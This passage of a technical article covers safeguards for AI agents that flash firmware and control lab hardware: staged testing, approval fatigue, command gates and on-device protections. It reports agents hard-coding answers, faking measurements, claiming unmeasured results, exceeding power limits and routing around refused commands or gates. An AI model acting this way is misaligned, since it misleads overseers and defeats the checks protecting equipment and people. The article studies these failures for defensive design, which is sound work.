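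Neither evaluation appears to have included device commands. AgentTrust's test categories cover files, networks, code execution, credentials, data theft and system settings, while AgentWall's cases involve files, shell commands and databases. By default, AgentTrust allows any action that matches no rule or risk pattern, and `python3 dim.py` would probably match none. AgentTrust's low error rates are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on firmware work. An engineer could add rules for flashing tools and device files, but the rules would still have to detect a device call inside a script.

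### Emulator, spare board, real device

Another way to protect files is to hold an agent's changes until the user accepts them, as Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, does. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. A command to a chip takes effect at once, so the nearest equivalent is to try it first on expendable hardware.

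| Stage | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Emulator | Wrong logic, crashes, bad responses to simulated inputs | Heat, current, wiring mistakes, undocumented behaviour |
| Spare board with a current-limited supply | Firmware that will not start, locked chips, many short circuits | Slow wear, differences between boards, the behaviour of the full machine |
| Real device | Problems that need the real motor, heater or load | Damage that appears later |

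The emulator is the best place to run most of the agent's attempts, and EmbedGym's emulator matched real boards on 59 of 60 firmware files.

On the spare board, a lamp or resistor can replace the motor or heater. The bench supply's current limit should be only slightly above what the board normally draws. Suppose the board draws at most 60 milliamps, the limit is 100, and two pins drive the same wire in opposite directions. If this fault would add 55 milliamps, as in the earlier example, the total would reach 115. The supply then lowers its voltage and the board probably resets, which makes the fault visible. The limit is more reliable at exposing the fault than at preventing damage, because up to 40 milliamps can still flow through a pin that can safely carry only 20.

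A board with Wi-Fi may briefly draw several hundred milliamps when it transmits, so the current limit on its supply has to be set too high to detect an extra 55 milliamps. The method can also fail if the USB cable powers the board too, because current can then bypass the bench supply.

Before the firmware goes onto the real device, someone should power-cycle the spare board, since some damage appears only at the next start. The real device should then get the same file that passed on the spare board, with a matching hash, not a fresh build. If the spare board dies, the agent should stop until someone knows why, instead of trying a second board as the Teensy hobbyist did.

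The stages reduce risk even when they catch no errors, because the agent makes fewer attempts on the device that matters. In the earlier example, 720 attempts in a day carried a 51% chance of lasting damage. If the agent makes 700 of them on an emulator or a spare board, the chance of lasting damage to the main device falls to 2%, and if only the final version runs on that device, the chance falls to 0.1%.

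This order suits development boards, which are cheap and often have emulators, but works poorly for laptops. An accurate emulator of an undocumented controller like the Surface's would be hard to build, and an agent would need a second laptop to test its guesses on spare hardware.

### What human approval can catch

A person can stop an irreversible step, and often knows facts that aren't available to the software, such as which of two identical boards contains the only copy of a calibration. But people stop reading approval prompts when there are too many, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

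Anthropic's figures from August 2026 show that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands.

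Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic doesn't describe any of the dangerous commands as hardware commands. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers, supports this, though it relies on self-reports. The developers reported how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. About 64% often did so for at least one kind, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, did so more often than other developers for six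 of the seven kinds. An engineer who reads every line of firmware may therefore still approve, without close review, the command that loads it.

Asking for approval before every flash would quickly use up a person's attention. An agent that flashes a board every two minutes would produce 50 prompts in an hour and 40 minutes. By about that many prompts, Anthropic's testers had almost stopped noticing danger. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who tire as prompts accumulate, and found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. The paper assumed the amount of fatigue, but its conclusion is hard to dispute.

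People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, but the gap suggests that they read plans before answering.

For hardware, this favours a few prompts where recovery becomes harder. The agent could flash the spare board freely, then ask before it first writes to the real device, changes a bootloader or sets a fuse. The prompt should name the device and the exact image, and state whether a tested backup exists. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable.

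According to the same study, agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies a request. If an engineer refuses a flash command, the agent may write a script that does the same thing. A refusal is reliable only if the agent's account cannot reach the device without approval.

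## Tools that check every hardware command

A command gate is a program between an agent and a device that checks each hardware command against fixed rules before passing it on. Only the gate can reach the device, so the agent has to send the gate a request to change a voltage or move a motor. The agent usually sends requests through typed tools, which accept only named parameters of fixed kinds, such as a number of volts. If Copilot's only access to Darcy's laptop had been a typed tool that set the brightness to a level from 0 to 9, it could not have sent the controller any other command.

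### One request allowed, one refused

Gigaclank's *rs3005p-mcp* describes an MCP server for a bench power supply that delivers up to 30 volts and 5 amps. The operator lists the boards that may be connected, with a maximum voltage, current and power for each, and the server rejects any request above those limits. Without this list, only the supply's own limits apply, and 30 volts is far more than a 3.3-volt chip can withstand.

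The pseudocode below shows a simpler gate of this kind. "Refuse" means the gate logs the request, gives the agent the reason and leaves the voltage unchanged.

```
function set_voltage(board, volts):
    rule = limits[board]
    if rule does not exist:             refuse "unknown board"
    if supply.identity != rule.supply:  refuse "wrong supply"
    if volts is not a finite number:    refuse "invalid voltage"
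    if volts < 0 or volts > rule.max:   refuse "outside limits"
```

    log(board, volts)
    supply.send(volts)
    wait 0.2 seconds
    measured = voltmeter.read()
    log(measured)
    if measured differs from volts by more than 0.05:
        supply.switch_off()
        report "failed", measured
    else:
        report "done", measured
```

Suppose the limit for a sensor board is 3.4 volts and the supply is already on at 3.0 volts.

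| Step | Request for 3.3 volts | Request for 5.0 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the board on the list? | Yes | Yes |
| Is this the right supply? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the voltage a finite number? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it between 0 and 3.4? | Yes | No |
| Sent to the supply | 3.3 volts | Nothing |
| Voltage at the board | 3.31 volts, measured | Still 3.0 volts |
| Reply to the agent | Done, 3.31 volts | Refused, outside limits |

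Many boards run on 5 volts, so an agent that confused two boards could easily make the second request. The gate rejects it whatever reasons the agent gives. The test for a finite number matters because most programming languages have a special value, "not a number", that is neither above nor below any limit and would pass the range check.

The gate also has to handle incomplete requests. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes a gate for laboratory equipment that rejects a proposal with a missing setting instead of filling in a default. The gate's limits are levels the equipment can sustain, which are lower than the absolute maximum.

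The command to switch a power supply's output off usually needs no limit, and in *devpsu*, another power-supply server, the agent can always use it. The operator can also set a ceiling, for example 5.5 volts and 2 amps, that the agent cannot exceed even with a user's approval.

Limits are useful only if the agent can't loosen them. *Agentic HIL*, a gate for flashing and testing boards, keeps its configuration outside the agent's workspace and lets the agent narrow its own permissions but not widen them. Gigaclank's server is less strict because an agent can switch to another board's higher limits by adding `confirm_widen=true` to its request, and the description doesn't mention human approval. Having to add the flag might stop a careless switch, but not an agent that is confidently wrong about which board is connected.

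Keysight, which makes test equipment, combines an automatic check with human approval. Its server accepts only commands listed in a file that defines each instrument, so the model can't invent a command, and an engineer must approve every sequence before it runs. An engineer who has already approved fifty sequences that day may review the next one less carefully, so at that point the file does more than the approval to prevent mistakes.

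### The same rules as a prompt and as code

A laboratory could instead put its limits in the agent's instructions. In *APEXA*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at Argonne National Laboratory, where motors position equipment in an X-ray beam. They gave four models 50 requests that a safe system should refuse, such as moving a motor past its limit. When the rules were in a prompt of about 700 tokens, the models sent 15 dangerous commands in 200 trials. No dangerous commands got through when the program that controls the motors ran five checks.

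The motors were simulated, and the researchers wrote the checks for the same kinds of hazard they tested, so the zero shows only that the code worked as intended. The 15 failures are more informative. Nine were single moves that were too large and four were positions out of range, and a program can catch both kinds by comparing two numbers. Only one of the 15 came from a planted instruction.

### Six models at a radio bench

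*LoopHIL*, published in October 2026, compares agents with and without a gate on real hardware. The bench had two software-controlled radios, a small tag built around a microcontroller, and a commercial receiver. The tag sends data by changing how its antenna reflects a steady wave from one of the radios, and produces no radio wave of its own. Tag firmware with a timing error of half a percent can run normally while the receiver rejects everything the tag sends.

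Six models each attempted four tasks twice, once in their maker's usual coding agent, with a terminal and the hardware attached, and once through the researchers' harness. In the harness, the agent could use the hardware only through typed tools for compiling and flashing firmware, setting the carrier and taking measurements. The agent also had to write a specification of the link, which the harness checked and locked so that the agent couldn't lower the target later. A series of tests then measured the link, stopped at the first fault and identified the device responsible.

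| Task | Completed without the harness | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit a plain carrier and plot its strength | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Send packets between the two radios and decode 100 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Send packets from the tag and decode 100 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Send packets from the tag that the commercial receiver accepts, 500 in all | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| All tasks | 13 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

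Claude Opus 5.5 completed every task with or without the harness. With the harness, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four tasks instead of two, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed four instead of three. The two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, completed one of their eight runs without the harness and three with it. Agents that completed a task both ways typically took half as long with the harness.

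Each condition was run only once, so any single result could be luck. But no model failed with the harness at a task it had completed without it, so all six changes in outcome were improvements. If the harness made no difference, six changes would all be in the same direction only about 3% of the time. That calculation treats the runs as independent, a generous assumption because the same few models produced them.

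Both groups had hardware in the loop, so that doesn't explain the gain, contrary to the paper's summary. The groups differed in the harness as a whole, including expert notes and ready-made tools for setting up the commercial receiver, which helped most on the hardest task. The study therefore shows that an agent can work well within safety limits, but not that the limits improve results.

The clearest safety result concerns transmitting power. Without the harness, agents on the carrier task transmitted up to about 19 decibels more than the researchers had requested. Decibels are logarithmic:

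10^(19 ÷ 10) ≈ 79

The task asked for 1 milliwatt, but the strongest signal was about 79 milliwatts. With the harness, which enforces the limit in code, every run transmitted the requested power.

The harness did less to make reports reliable. Unsupported claims, meaning reported successes that an independent measurement did not confirm, fell from 7 in 11 failed runs without the harness to 4 in 5 with it. The number fell because fewer runs failed, and the agents were no more honest about the remaining failures. All of the unsupported claims came from the two small models, which wrote the expected answer into the code, reported values that no measurement could produce or generated the "measurement" in software.

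### When saving energy cost the link

The researchers then repeated the hardest task with an energy meter and asked the agents to reduce the tag's power once the link worked. Agents with the harness succeeded in one of six runs, down from five, while agents without it succeeded in two of six.

The extra work had to fit in the same time, and each change to save power could also disturb the tag's timing. The harness's decoder tolerated more timing error than the commercial receiver, so a change could pass the harness's tests and still break the link. In one run, the receiver stopped decoding after the agent changed how the tag sent data, and the agent had to reverse the change.

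In five of the six runs where the agent measured power, it reduced power by 19% to 96%, and the tag still sent valid data. In three runs, however, the agent reported power figures it had never measured, and in another it reported a saving although the power had risen.

### A filter for a trapped-ion laboratory

Typed tools limit an agent to operations that someone has already written. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) describes a gate that lets an agent write its own programs. The team's laboratory at Duke University traps charged atoms and controls them with lasers, voltages and radio signals. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the scripts that calibrate the apparatus.

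Their threat model is an agent that means no harm but may send a dangerous command because it reasons badly or reads hostile text in a log. Every script goes through a filter before it can run:

1. A syntax check rejects scripts with forbidden constructs, such as commands to the laboratory's computer.
2. A simulator on another machine runs the script and lists every hardware operation it would perform.
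3. The filter compares each frequency, amplitude and voltage with the limits the operator has set for that device.
4. If every value is within its limits, the filter issues a token that permits this exact script to run once. If any value is too high or too low, it blocks the script. If it cannot reach a verdict, it blocks the script and refers it to a person.

Operations that risk irreversible damage always need a token from a person. No language model takes part in the filter's decisions.

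The filter checks what a script would do to each device, including values that build up inside a loop. This addresses the weakness of an approval prompt that shows only a file name, such as `dim.py`.

The researchers attacked their own filter with 1,932 test scripts and about 250 tests of its internal interfaces, using a second laboratory's control hardware with no atoms in the trap. The filter blocked every script that openly commanded a value beyond a limit. It also approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set, but those were of the kind it was built to handle. It rejects scripts in which a measurement visibly determines the next operation, even harmless ones.

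Some deliberately disguised scripts got through, because a general-purpose programming language always allows another way to write a forbidden operation that a syntax check won't recognise. All of these scripts used an indirect construct that none of the calibration scripts needed, so the researchers propose permitting only familiar constructs. The simulator also leaves out some features of the real devices, and a separate tool could run an agent's file before the filter had reviewed it.

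Wang and colleagues guarantee only that the hardware is protected. A script can stay within every limit and still run a meaningless experiment. While working to cancel magnetic noise, the agent repeatedly declared too early that it had finished, and a person had to tell it to try another approach.

### Hazards the rules leave out

A gate can also approve a harmful command because the gate's information is wrong. The harness in *LoopHIL* calculates the tag's radio emissions from values that the firmware declares. Suppose the permitted band ends at 928 megahertz, the carrier is at 927, and the firmware declares that the tag will shift it by 0.8. The gate calculates a signal at 927.8 and approves the command. If a timer in the firmware runs twice as fast as declared, the shift is 1.6 and the signal is at 928.6, outside the band. The harness's measurements could reveal the error, but only after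 the tag had transmitted.

The trapped-ion filter checks what a script does in simulation instead of relying on what it declares, but it tests only one path through the script. Its simulated light detector always counts zero, so if a script raises a voltage only when the count is above 5, the simulator never reaches that line. The syntax check catches obvious cases. Simulating every path isn't practical, since 20 measurements with two outcomes each give more than a million paths.

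Someone also has to anticipate each hazard. For example, several laser channels feeding one beam may each stay within their own limits while their combined power is too high. The filter catches this only if the operator has written a limit for the total. The paper says in one place that the filter blocks commands to devices the operator has not configured, and in another that it lets them through. An engineer should test that case before relying on such a filter.

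A list of permitted commands protects better against unknown hazards than a list of forbidden ones. Nobody outside Microsoft could have listed every dangerous command to the Surface's controller, but a checking tool could have allowed only the few that the Linux drivers identify as reads.

### Safe commands in a harmful sequence

Checking commands one at a time can miss damage that comes from their order or number. Suppose a gate lets an agent switch on a heater for up to 60 seconds per request. Ten 60-second requests in a row would keep it on for ten minutes, although each one is within the limit. To prevent this, the gate would need a record of earlier requests and a second rule, such as a maximum total time per hour.

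*devpsu* always lets the agent switch off the power, even during a flash, when doing so could leave the board without firmware. Only a warning in the tool's description discourages this. A gate that handled both flashing and power could make the agent wait until the flash finished.

Some rules have to check the state of the equipment as well as the command. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn written laboratory rules into such checks for robots. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach blocks the robot from pouring either one into a container that already holds the other.

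In a simulated laboratory, the full system had an unsafe-event rate of 23.8%, versus 39.5% when a model without special training translated the rules. Much of the remaining risk probably comes from translation, because the full system reproduced the exact condition for only 23.1% of rules from unfamiliar sources. An engineer can write the rules by hand for a bench with a few known hazards.

### Other paths to the device

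A gate protects a device only if every command has to pass through it. *devpsu* has a command-line option, `raw`, that sends text straight to the power supply. An agent with a terminal could probably use it to set a voltage that the MCP server would refuse, or write its own script to open the serial port. Since agents may look for another route after a refusal, the gate needs to run under a separate account or on a separate computer, with sole access to the device.

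The designs differ in how tightly they restrict access to the hardware. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) describes a microscope server that trusts any program that calls it, and leaves protection against rogue programs to future work. In *LoopHIL*, agents can write their own analysis scripts, but the scripts run in a sandbox without USB, serial or network access. *Agentic HIL* will not flash a board while the configuration permits raw debugger commands or a full erase, presumably because either would let an agent bypass its checks. It can also share a board over a network, but without authentication, so its documentation restricts that use to trusted networks.

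The trapped-ion laboratory has an oven that supplies atoms to the trap, controlled through a serial link that the filter can't monitor. The researchers gave the agent no connection to the oven. Withholding access is the simplest solution for any hazardous device that the task does not require.

### Measuring success independently

A reply of "accepted" means only that a command has passed the checks. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an agent operated a machine that makes mirrors by depositing very thin layers of metal and carbon. The control software accepted one form of a command to a power supply and then discarded it without an error, so the caller treated the supply as on when it was off. An abort command also returned immediately, although a safe shutdown took about 30 seconds.

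In another run, the machine completed every step without an alarm, but the operator had forgotten to load the glass. Neither the safety checks nor the agent could detect an empty holder. A person found the mistake when measuring the product later that day.

Sometimes the command never runs. Tripathi and colleagues found that a network gateway could drop a model's tool call without reporting it. The models then wrote complete reports of analysis that had never run, with tables, file sizes and a statement that two checksums matched. The researchers' harness now looks for replies that contain a tool call when no tool has run, and makes the model try again. From their description, this check might miss an invented result that contains no tool call. It also doesn't verify that a tool that did run gave a correct answer.

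Independent measurement covers these cases if the agent can't alter it. The graders in *LoopHIL* decoded the agents' radio recordings with their own software, confirmed that the radio had made the recordings, and compared the agents' logs with the commercial receiver's output. A grader that read only the agents' result files would have counted all 11 unsupported claims as successes.

The test also needs checking, because a test that always passes provides no evidence. In its demonstration, *Agentic HIL* runs the same test once with the correct expected message and once with a deliberately wrong one, to show that the test can fail.

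Penkov and colleagues let their agent read and write only its own project. People measured the mirrors with X-rays and entered the results. The first two mirrors came from a recipe that had passed every check, yet their repeating layers were about 20% too thick. The researchers gave the agent these figures, and it corrected its deposition times. The layers in the next two mirrors were within 2.3% and 0.8% of the target thickness.

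## Protections built into the device

A check inside the device applies to every program that can reach the device, including one that bypasses a command gate. Engineers designed most of these checks to stop attackers and help the device survive failed updates, so some of them catch only part of what an agent can do wrong.

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-193, sets out three aims for such checks: protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that happen anyway, and recover from them quickly. On PCs, according to *Signed Recovery*, signed updates protect the firmware, checks at start-up detect changes, and a signed replacement image restores the firmware.

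If an agent uses its owner's password, the device treats it as authorised. Recovery therefore matters more against an agent's mistakes than against an outsider who never gets in.

| Protection | What it checks | When | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write protection | Whether an address is in a locked area | At every erase or write | Writes to unlocked areas, or to any area once someone opens the lock |
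| Signed updates | Whether the image has an approved signature | Before installing it | Faulty images with a valid signature |
| Secure Boot | Signatures on start-up programs | At each start | Commands that programs send later |
| Blocked downgrades | The image's version or counter | Before installing or starting it | New versions with new faults |
| Button, jumper or screw | Whether someone is at the device | Before opening a lock | Anything the agent does afterwards |
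| Two firmware copies | Whether the new copy has confirmed that it works | At each restart | Faults that appear after confirmation |
| Watchdog timer | Whether the firmware still restarts the timer | Continuously | Firmware that runs but does the wrong thing |
| Voltage or temperature limit | The voltage or temperature itself | Continuously | Damage that happens within the limit |

### Locked flash

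A flash chip typically has a few settings bits that make part of its memory read-only. If a program tries to erase or write to that part, the chip ignores the command. A program could clear those bits first, so many chips also have a pin that can lock them. While the board holds that pin at the right voltage, software cannot change the bits. On the laptops that Ubuntu 17.10 affected, the driver could alter the protection settings, so evidently nothing was locking them.

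Many PCs also lock the boot firmware's flash during start-up and keep it locked until the next restart, so an update program can't write the new image itself. It passes the image to the boot firmware, which checks the signature in a protected environment where it can still unlock the flash, as *Signed Capsule Update* describes. Brown's eMachines PC apparently had no such lock, since flashrom rewrote the whole chip from Linux.

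Write protection usually has to leave some areas writable, because the boot firmware saves its settings there. Locking only the code would not have protected the MSI laptop that failed after a command deleted its UEFI variables. Winbond's *NIST SP800-193 Resiliency* describes a stricter design, in which the flash chip erases or writes protected sections only for a sender that can prove it has a secret key. This design could protect settings as well as code, but if a program with the key approves every request, an agent can send its requests through that program.

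### A person at the device

On a Chromebook, a separate security chip controls what a computer can do through a debug cable. With the default settings, according to Chromium's *Google Security Chip (GSC) Case Closed Debugging (CCD)*, the computer can read the embedded controller's console but can't type commands into it. It also can't flash the controller or the boot firmware, or override write protection. To allow these, the owner normally has to "open" the security chip:

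1. Put the Chromebook into recovery mode and turn on developer mode.
2. Run `gsctool -a -o` on the Chromebook.
3. Press the power button each time a prompt appears over the next five minutes.
4. Turn developer mode on again after the restart, because opening the chip clears it.

An agent that runs the command still needs a person to press the button. Write protection also has a physical check. By default, it is on while the battery is connected and off when someone disconnects the battery. A Chromebox has no battery, so it uses a screw instead.

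A button press shows that someone is there, but not that they understand what they are allowing. An agent can ask its user to press the button, and a user who wants the task finished will probably do it. The permission also outlasts the task. The security chip stays open through an ordinary restart and closes only when the chip itself restarts or loses power, so an agent that later starts a different job still has access.

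Firmware developers often need to remove these checks in advance. Chromium's documentation warns that flashing broken boot firmware before opening the security chip may make the device impossible to restore. The simplest precaution is to run two commands on the chip's console. `ccd reset factory` allows every function at all times and permanently turns off write protection, and `ccd testlab enable` removes the need to press the button. Both make recovery easier for the developer, but they also leave no check on the device to stop an agent.

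A password is a reasonable compromise. An owner who sets one while the chip is open can later reopen the chip without developer mode, even when the Chromebook won't start. The agent doesn't need to know the password. If the owner has already run the factory reset command, `ccd reset` restores the default permissions, and `wp follow_batt_pres atboot` ties write protection to the battery again.

### Signed updates that disable laptops

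A signature check can't detect faults in firmware the manufacturer has signed. *HP BIOS updates are bricking laptops through Windows Update* (Jacobs) collects reports from 2026 of HP business laptops that would not start, crashed or ran their fans at full speed after official updates. Users named two BIOS versions for the ZBook Ultra G1a and two for the EliteBook X G1a. HP had marked the updates as critical, so Windows could install them automatically and owners had little chance to postpone them.

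These user reports don't show what share of laptops failed. HP has acknowledged the problem. Some owners recovered with HP's tool for downgrading the BIOS over a network, but it worked only with HP's USB-C network adapter. An engineer should therefore check the recovery route before letting an agent install official updates, as with firmware that the agent wrote.

Many devices also block downgrades, because an attacker could otherwise install an old signed version with a known flaw. *Bootloader*, the documentation for the open-source microcontroller bootloader MCUboot, describes two methods. The simpler one compares version numbers, but it works only if each update overwrites the old firmware, so the device has no second copy to fall back on.

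The other method gives each image a security counter, separate from its version number, and stores the current counter in a trusted part of the device. The bootloader accepts an image only if its counter is at least as high as the stored one. Suppose version 2.0 has counter 3, and versions 2.1 and 2.2 both have counter 4. A device running 2.2 can go back to 2.1 but not to 2.0. If 2.1 and 2.2 share a fault that stops a motor, the device can't return to 2.0, its last working version. The manufacturer should therefore raise the counter only for security fixes, and only once the new version has proved reliable.

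### One update with two copies

A device that stores two firmware images can recover from a bad one without a person or an external programmer. In swap mode, the MCUboot bootloader divides the flash into a main slot, from which the device runs, and a spare slot. Marks at the end of each slot record whether a swap has finished and whether the firmware has confirmed that it works.

Suppose a device runs version 1.0 and an agent has written version 1.1.

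| Event | Main slot | Spare slot | What the next restart does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device runs normally | 1.0, confirmed | Empty | Starts 1.0 |
| The agent writes 1.1 and requests a trial | 1.0, confirmed | 1.1, awaiting trial | Swaps the copies and starts 1.1 |
| The device restarts | 1.1, unconfirmed | 1.0 | Swaps them back and starts 1.0 |
| 1.1 passes its own test and confirms | 1.1, confirmed | 1.0 | Starts 1.1 |

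Before the swap, the bootloader checks that the new image is intact and, if the developer has enabled signature checking, that its signature is valid. If the image fails a check, the bootloader erases it and starts version 1.0. The bootloader also records each step of the swap, so if the power is cut, it continues from the last recorded step at the next start.

Some of these checks are optional. When no swap is due, MCUboot verifies the image in the main slot only if the developer has turned that check on. An agent that sets up a new project could leave it off, and the firmware would still start normally, so the engineer should review the bootloader's configuration as well as the application.

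The two-copy design protects against bad updates that go through the bootloader, but not against a full chip erase. The bootloader has only one copy, stored outside both slots, and an agent with a debug probe can erase it along with both versions of the firmware.

A device without room for two full copies of its firmware can store a smaller recovery program instead. Microchip's *Mutable Code/Data Recovery* describes a limited version of the firmware that only starts another update, and recommends letting only authorised staff start the recovery.

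### A crash before confirmation

Suppose version 1.1 crashes while starting a sensor, before it has marked itself as confirmed. At the next restart, the bootloader finds an unconfirmed image, swaps the copies back and starts 1.0. The agent can then read the log and try again.

The fallback needs a restart, though, and firmware that hangs may never restart by itself. A watchdog timer solves this. This hardware timer counts down and resets the chip at zero unless the firmware keeps restarting the count. If 1.1 hangs, the count reaches zero, the watchdog resets the chip, and the bootloader restores 1.0. The bootloader should start the timer before it runs 1.1, in case 1.1 hangs before reaching its own watchdog code.

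A watchdog can also miss a hang. If the agent puts the code that restarts the count in a regular timer interrupt, that code may keep restarting the count while the main program is stuck. The count should restart only after the main program finishes its important work, such as reading the sensors and setting the heater.

After a device falls back from firmware 1.1 to 1.0, its console output may look normal. An agent that checks only for normal output could conclude that 1.1 works. It needs to check the running firmware's version number or hash before it reports success.

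The fallback restores only the firmware. If version 1.1 converted the saved settings to a new format before it crashed, version 1.0 may not be able to read them. New firmware should leave the old settings in place until it has confirmed the update.

### Confirming too early

Suppose the agent puts the confirmation on the first line of 1.1, and the sensor crash happens a second later. The bootloader finds a confirmed image and starts 1.1 again after every reset. Version 1.0 is still intact in the spare slot, but the bootloader never returns to it on its own. If the crash happens too soon for the device to accept a new command, someone has to repair the device with a debug probe or another recovery route.

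An agent might make the mistake of confirming the new firmware immediately because the automatic return to 1.0 looks like a bug during testing. The new firmware "disappears" at every second restart, and confirming it immediately stops this. An agent could also choose MCUboot's permanent swap, which skips the trial altogether.

The new firmware should confirm itself only after testing the functions the device needs for its next repair. On a remote sensor, it should at least connect to the update server and show that it can receive another image. A version that measures correctly but can't accept updates is worse than one that crashes, because a crash triggers the fallback.

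The length of the trial is a compromise. If version 1.1 slowly runs out of memory and crashes after ten minutes, a one-minute trial will miss the fault. A day-long trial would catch it, but any power cut during that day would remove a good version. The engineer should choose the test and its length, and the harness should not let the agent shorten them.

### Updates also wear out the flash

Swapping copies costs more erases than loading one copy through a debug probe. In one of MCUboot's methods, the firmware passes through a small scratch area, one piece at a time. The documentation gives the example of a 150 KB image, a 4 KB scratch area and flash rated for 10,000 erases. Each update erases the scratch area about 37.5 times:

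10,000 ÷ (150 ÷ 4) ≈ 267 updates

An agent that updates the device every five minutes would reach the rated number of erases in about 22 hours. If each attempt erased each page only once, this would take 35 days. If every version fails and the bootloader swaps it back, the device would reach the limit after about 133 attempts, or 11 hours. A 16 KB scratch area raises the number of updates before the limit to 1,067.

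MCUboot now recommends a method that needs no scratch area and erases each slot once per swap. Loading the new image also erases the spare slot once, so each successful update erases that slot twice, and the limit is about 5,000 updates. Even so, an agent should use the bootloader's update process only for versions that are nearly ready.

### What Secure Boot does not check

Secure Boot checks programs as the machine starts. The boot firmware verifies the bootloader's signature, and the bootloader verifies the operating system before starting it. According to Microsoft, the boot firmware on most Linux PCs first starts a small program called a shim, which Microsoft has signed, and the shim checks the bootloader GRUB2.

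None of these steps checks the commands that programs later send to a running controller. If a harmful command changes only the controller's settings, every signature may still pass Secure Boot's checks at the next start.

When a PC starts with Secure Boot, Linux can turn on lockdown, which limits even an administrator's access to hardware. Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)* lists the routes it restricts:

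| Route to the hardware | Does lockdown block it? |
|---|---|
| `/dev/mem` and raw input/output ports | Yes |
| Debugging files, including the embedded controller's | Yes |
| Drivers without a valid signature | Yes |
| Replacement ACPI tables and custom ACPI methods | Yes |
| I2C device files | Not on the list |
| UEFI variables | Not on the list |
| A signed driver's own device file | Not on the list |

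The gaps make sense because lockdown is meant to stop programs from altering the running kernel or reading its secrets. It blocks raw memory access because a program could use that access to change the kernel. A harmful voltage setting sent over I2C could damage a chip but doesn't threaten the kernel, so lockdown isn't designed to stop it.

Lockdown can also block legitimate work. A log in Red Hat's *Lockdown* shows lockdown refusing raw memory access to fwupd, the program that installs firmware updates on many Linux machines. Red Hat says the only way to turn lockdown off is to turn off Secure Boot, and an agent that meets this error may suggest that to the user. Turning off Secure Boot would remove both protections. On a Surface laptop without Microsoft's update, it would also meet one of the two conditions for the fault that Darcy found.

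### Flaws in trusted bootloaders

Secure Boot also depends on the programs it trusts. In 2025, Microsoft reported 20 flaws in three open-source bootloaders: 11 in GRUB2, four in U-Boot and five in Barebox. An attacker could use the GRUB2 flaws to get past Secure Boot and install malicious start-up code. The other two bootloaders mostly run on embedded devices, where an attacker would probably need physical access.

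Many of the flaws came from the same kind of arithmetic error. To read a link from a disk, for example, GRUB2 took the length given on the disk, added 1 and reserved that much memory. The length was a 64-bit number, so if an attacker set it to the largest possible value, adding 1 gave 0. GRUB2 then reserved no memory, but still copied the attacker's data and overwrote whatever came next in memory.

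Microsoft's researchers found the flaws with automated testing, manual review and the company's Security Copilot AI. They asked the AI for the five most pressing problems in one part of GRUB2. Three were false alarms, one was real but not exploitable, and one was a serious flaw. The AI then helped find similar code in other files and in the other bootloaders. Microsoft estimates that using the AI saved about a week. Its answers were useful to experts who could check each one, but an agent that tried to fix all five problems would have changed boot code unnecessarily in three cases.

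The maintainers released fixes in February 2025, but devices also need an updated list of versions to reject because the old bootloader still has a valid signature. Microsoft warns that updating Secure Boot can make a device unusable if its parts are no longer compatible with one another.

### Limits that software cannot change

Some protections need no firmware at all. A voltage regulator often sets its output with two resistors on the board. Suppose it has an internal reference of 0.8 volts and resistors of 100 and 32 kilohms:

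0.8 × (1 + 100 ÷ 32) = 3.3 volts

When a resistor sets a regulator's output voltage, software may be able to turn the regulator on or off, but someone would have to replace the resistor to change the voltage. A power chip whose voltage is set over I2C is more convenient, but it lacks this protection unless the designer adds a separate circuit that cuts the supply above a fixed voltage.

A temperature cut-out works similarly, disconnecting a heater above a fixed temperature. It is best if a person has to reset it, because one that resets itself lets faulty firmware heat the equipment to the limit over and over. The designer also has to choose what to protect, because a cut-out at 90 °C may prevent a fire but will not save a sample that spoils at 50 °C.

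### Microsoft's move to Rust

Microsoft wrote the new controller firmware for its business Surface models from scratch in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. In a statement that Slashdot reproduces, David Abzarian, chief architect for Surface, calls this project Secure EC. A second project, Patina, rewrites a core part of the UEFI firmware in Rust. Both are open source, so outsiders can check the code.

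Rust would have stopped the GRUB2 attack at the last step. Ordinary Rust code checks that data fits in the memory reserved for it, so the program would have halted with an error instead of overwriting adjacent memory. Firmware still needs some code that Rust can't check this way, such as code that writes to registers, but developers can keep it in a few small, clearly marked places.

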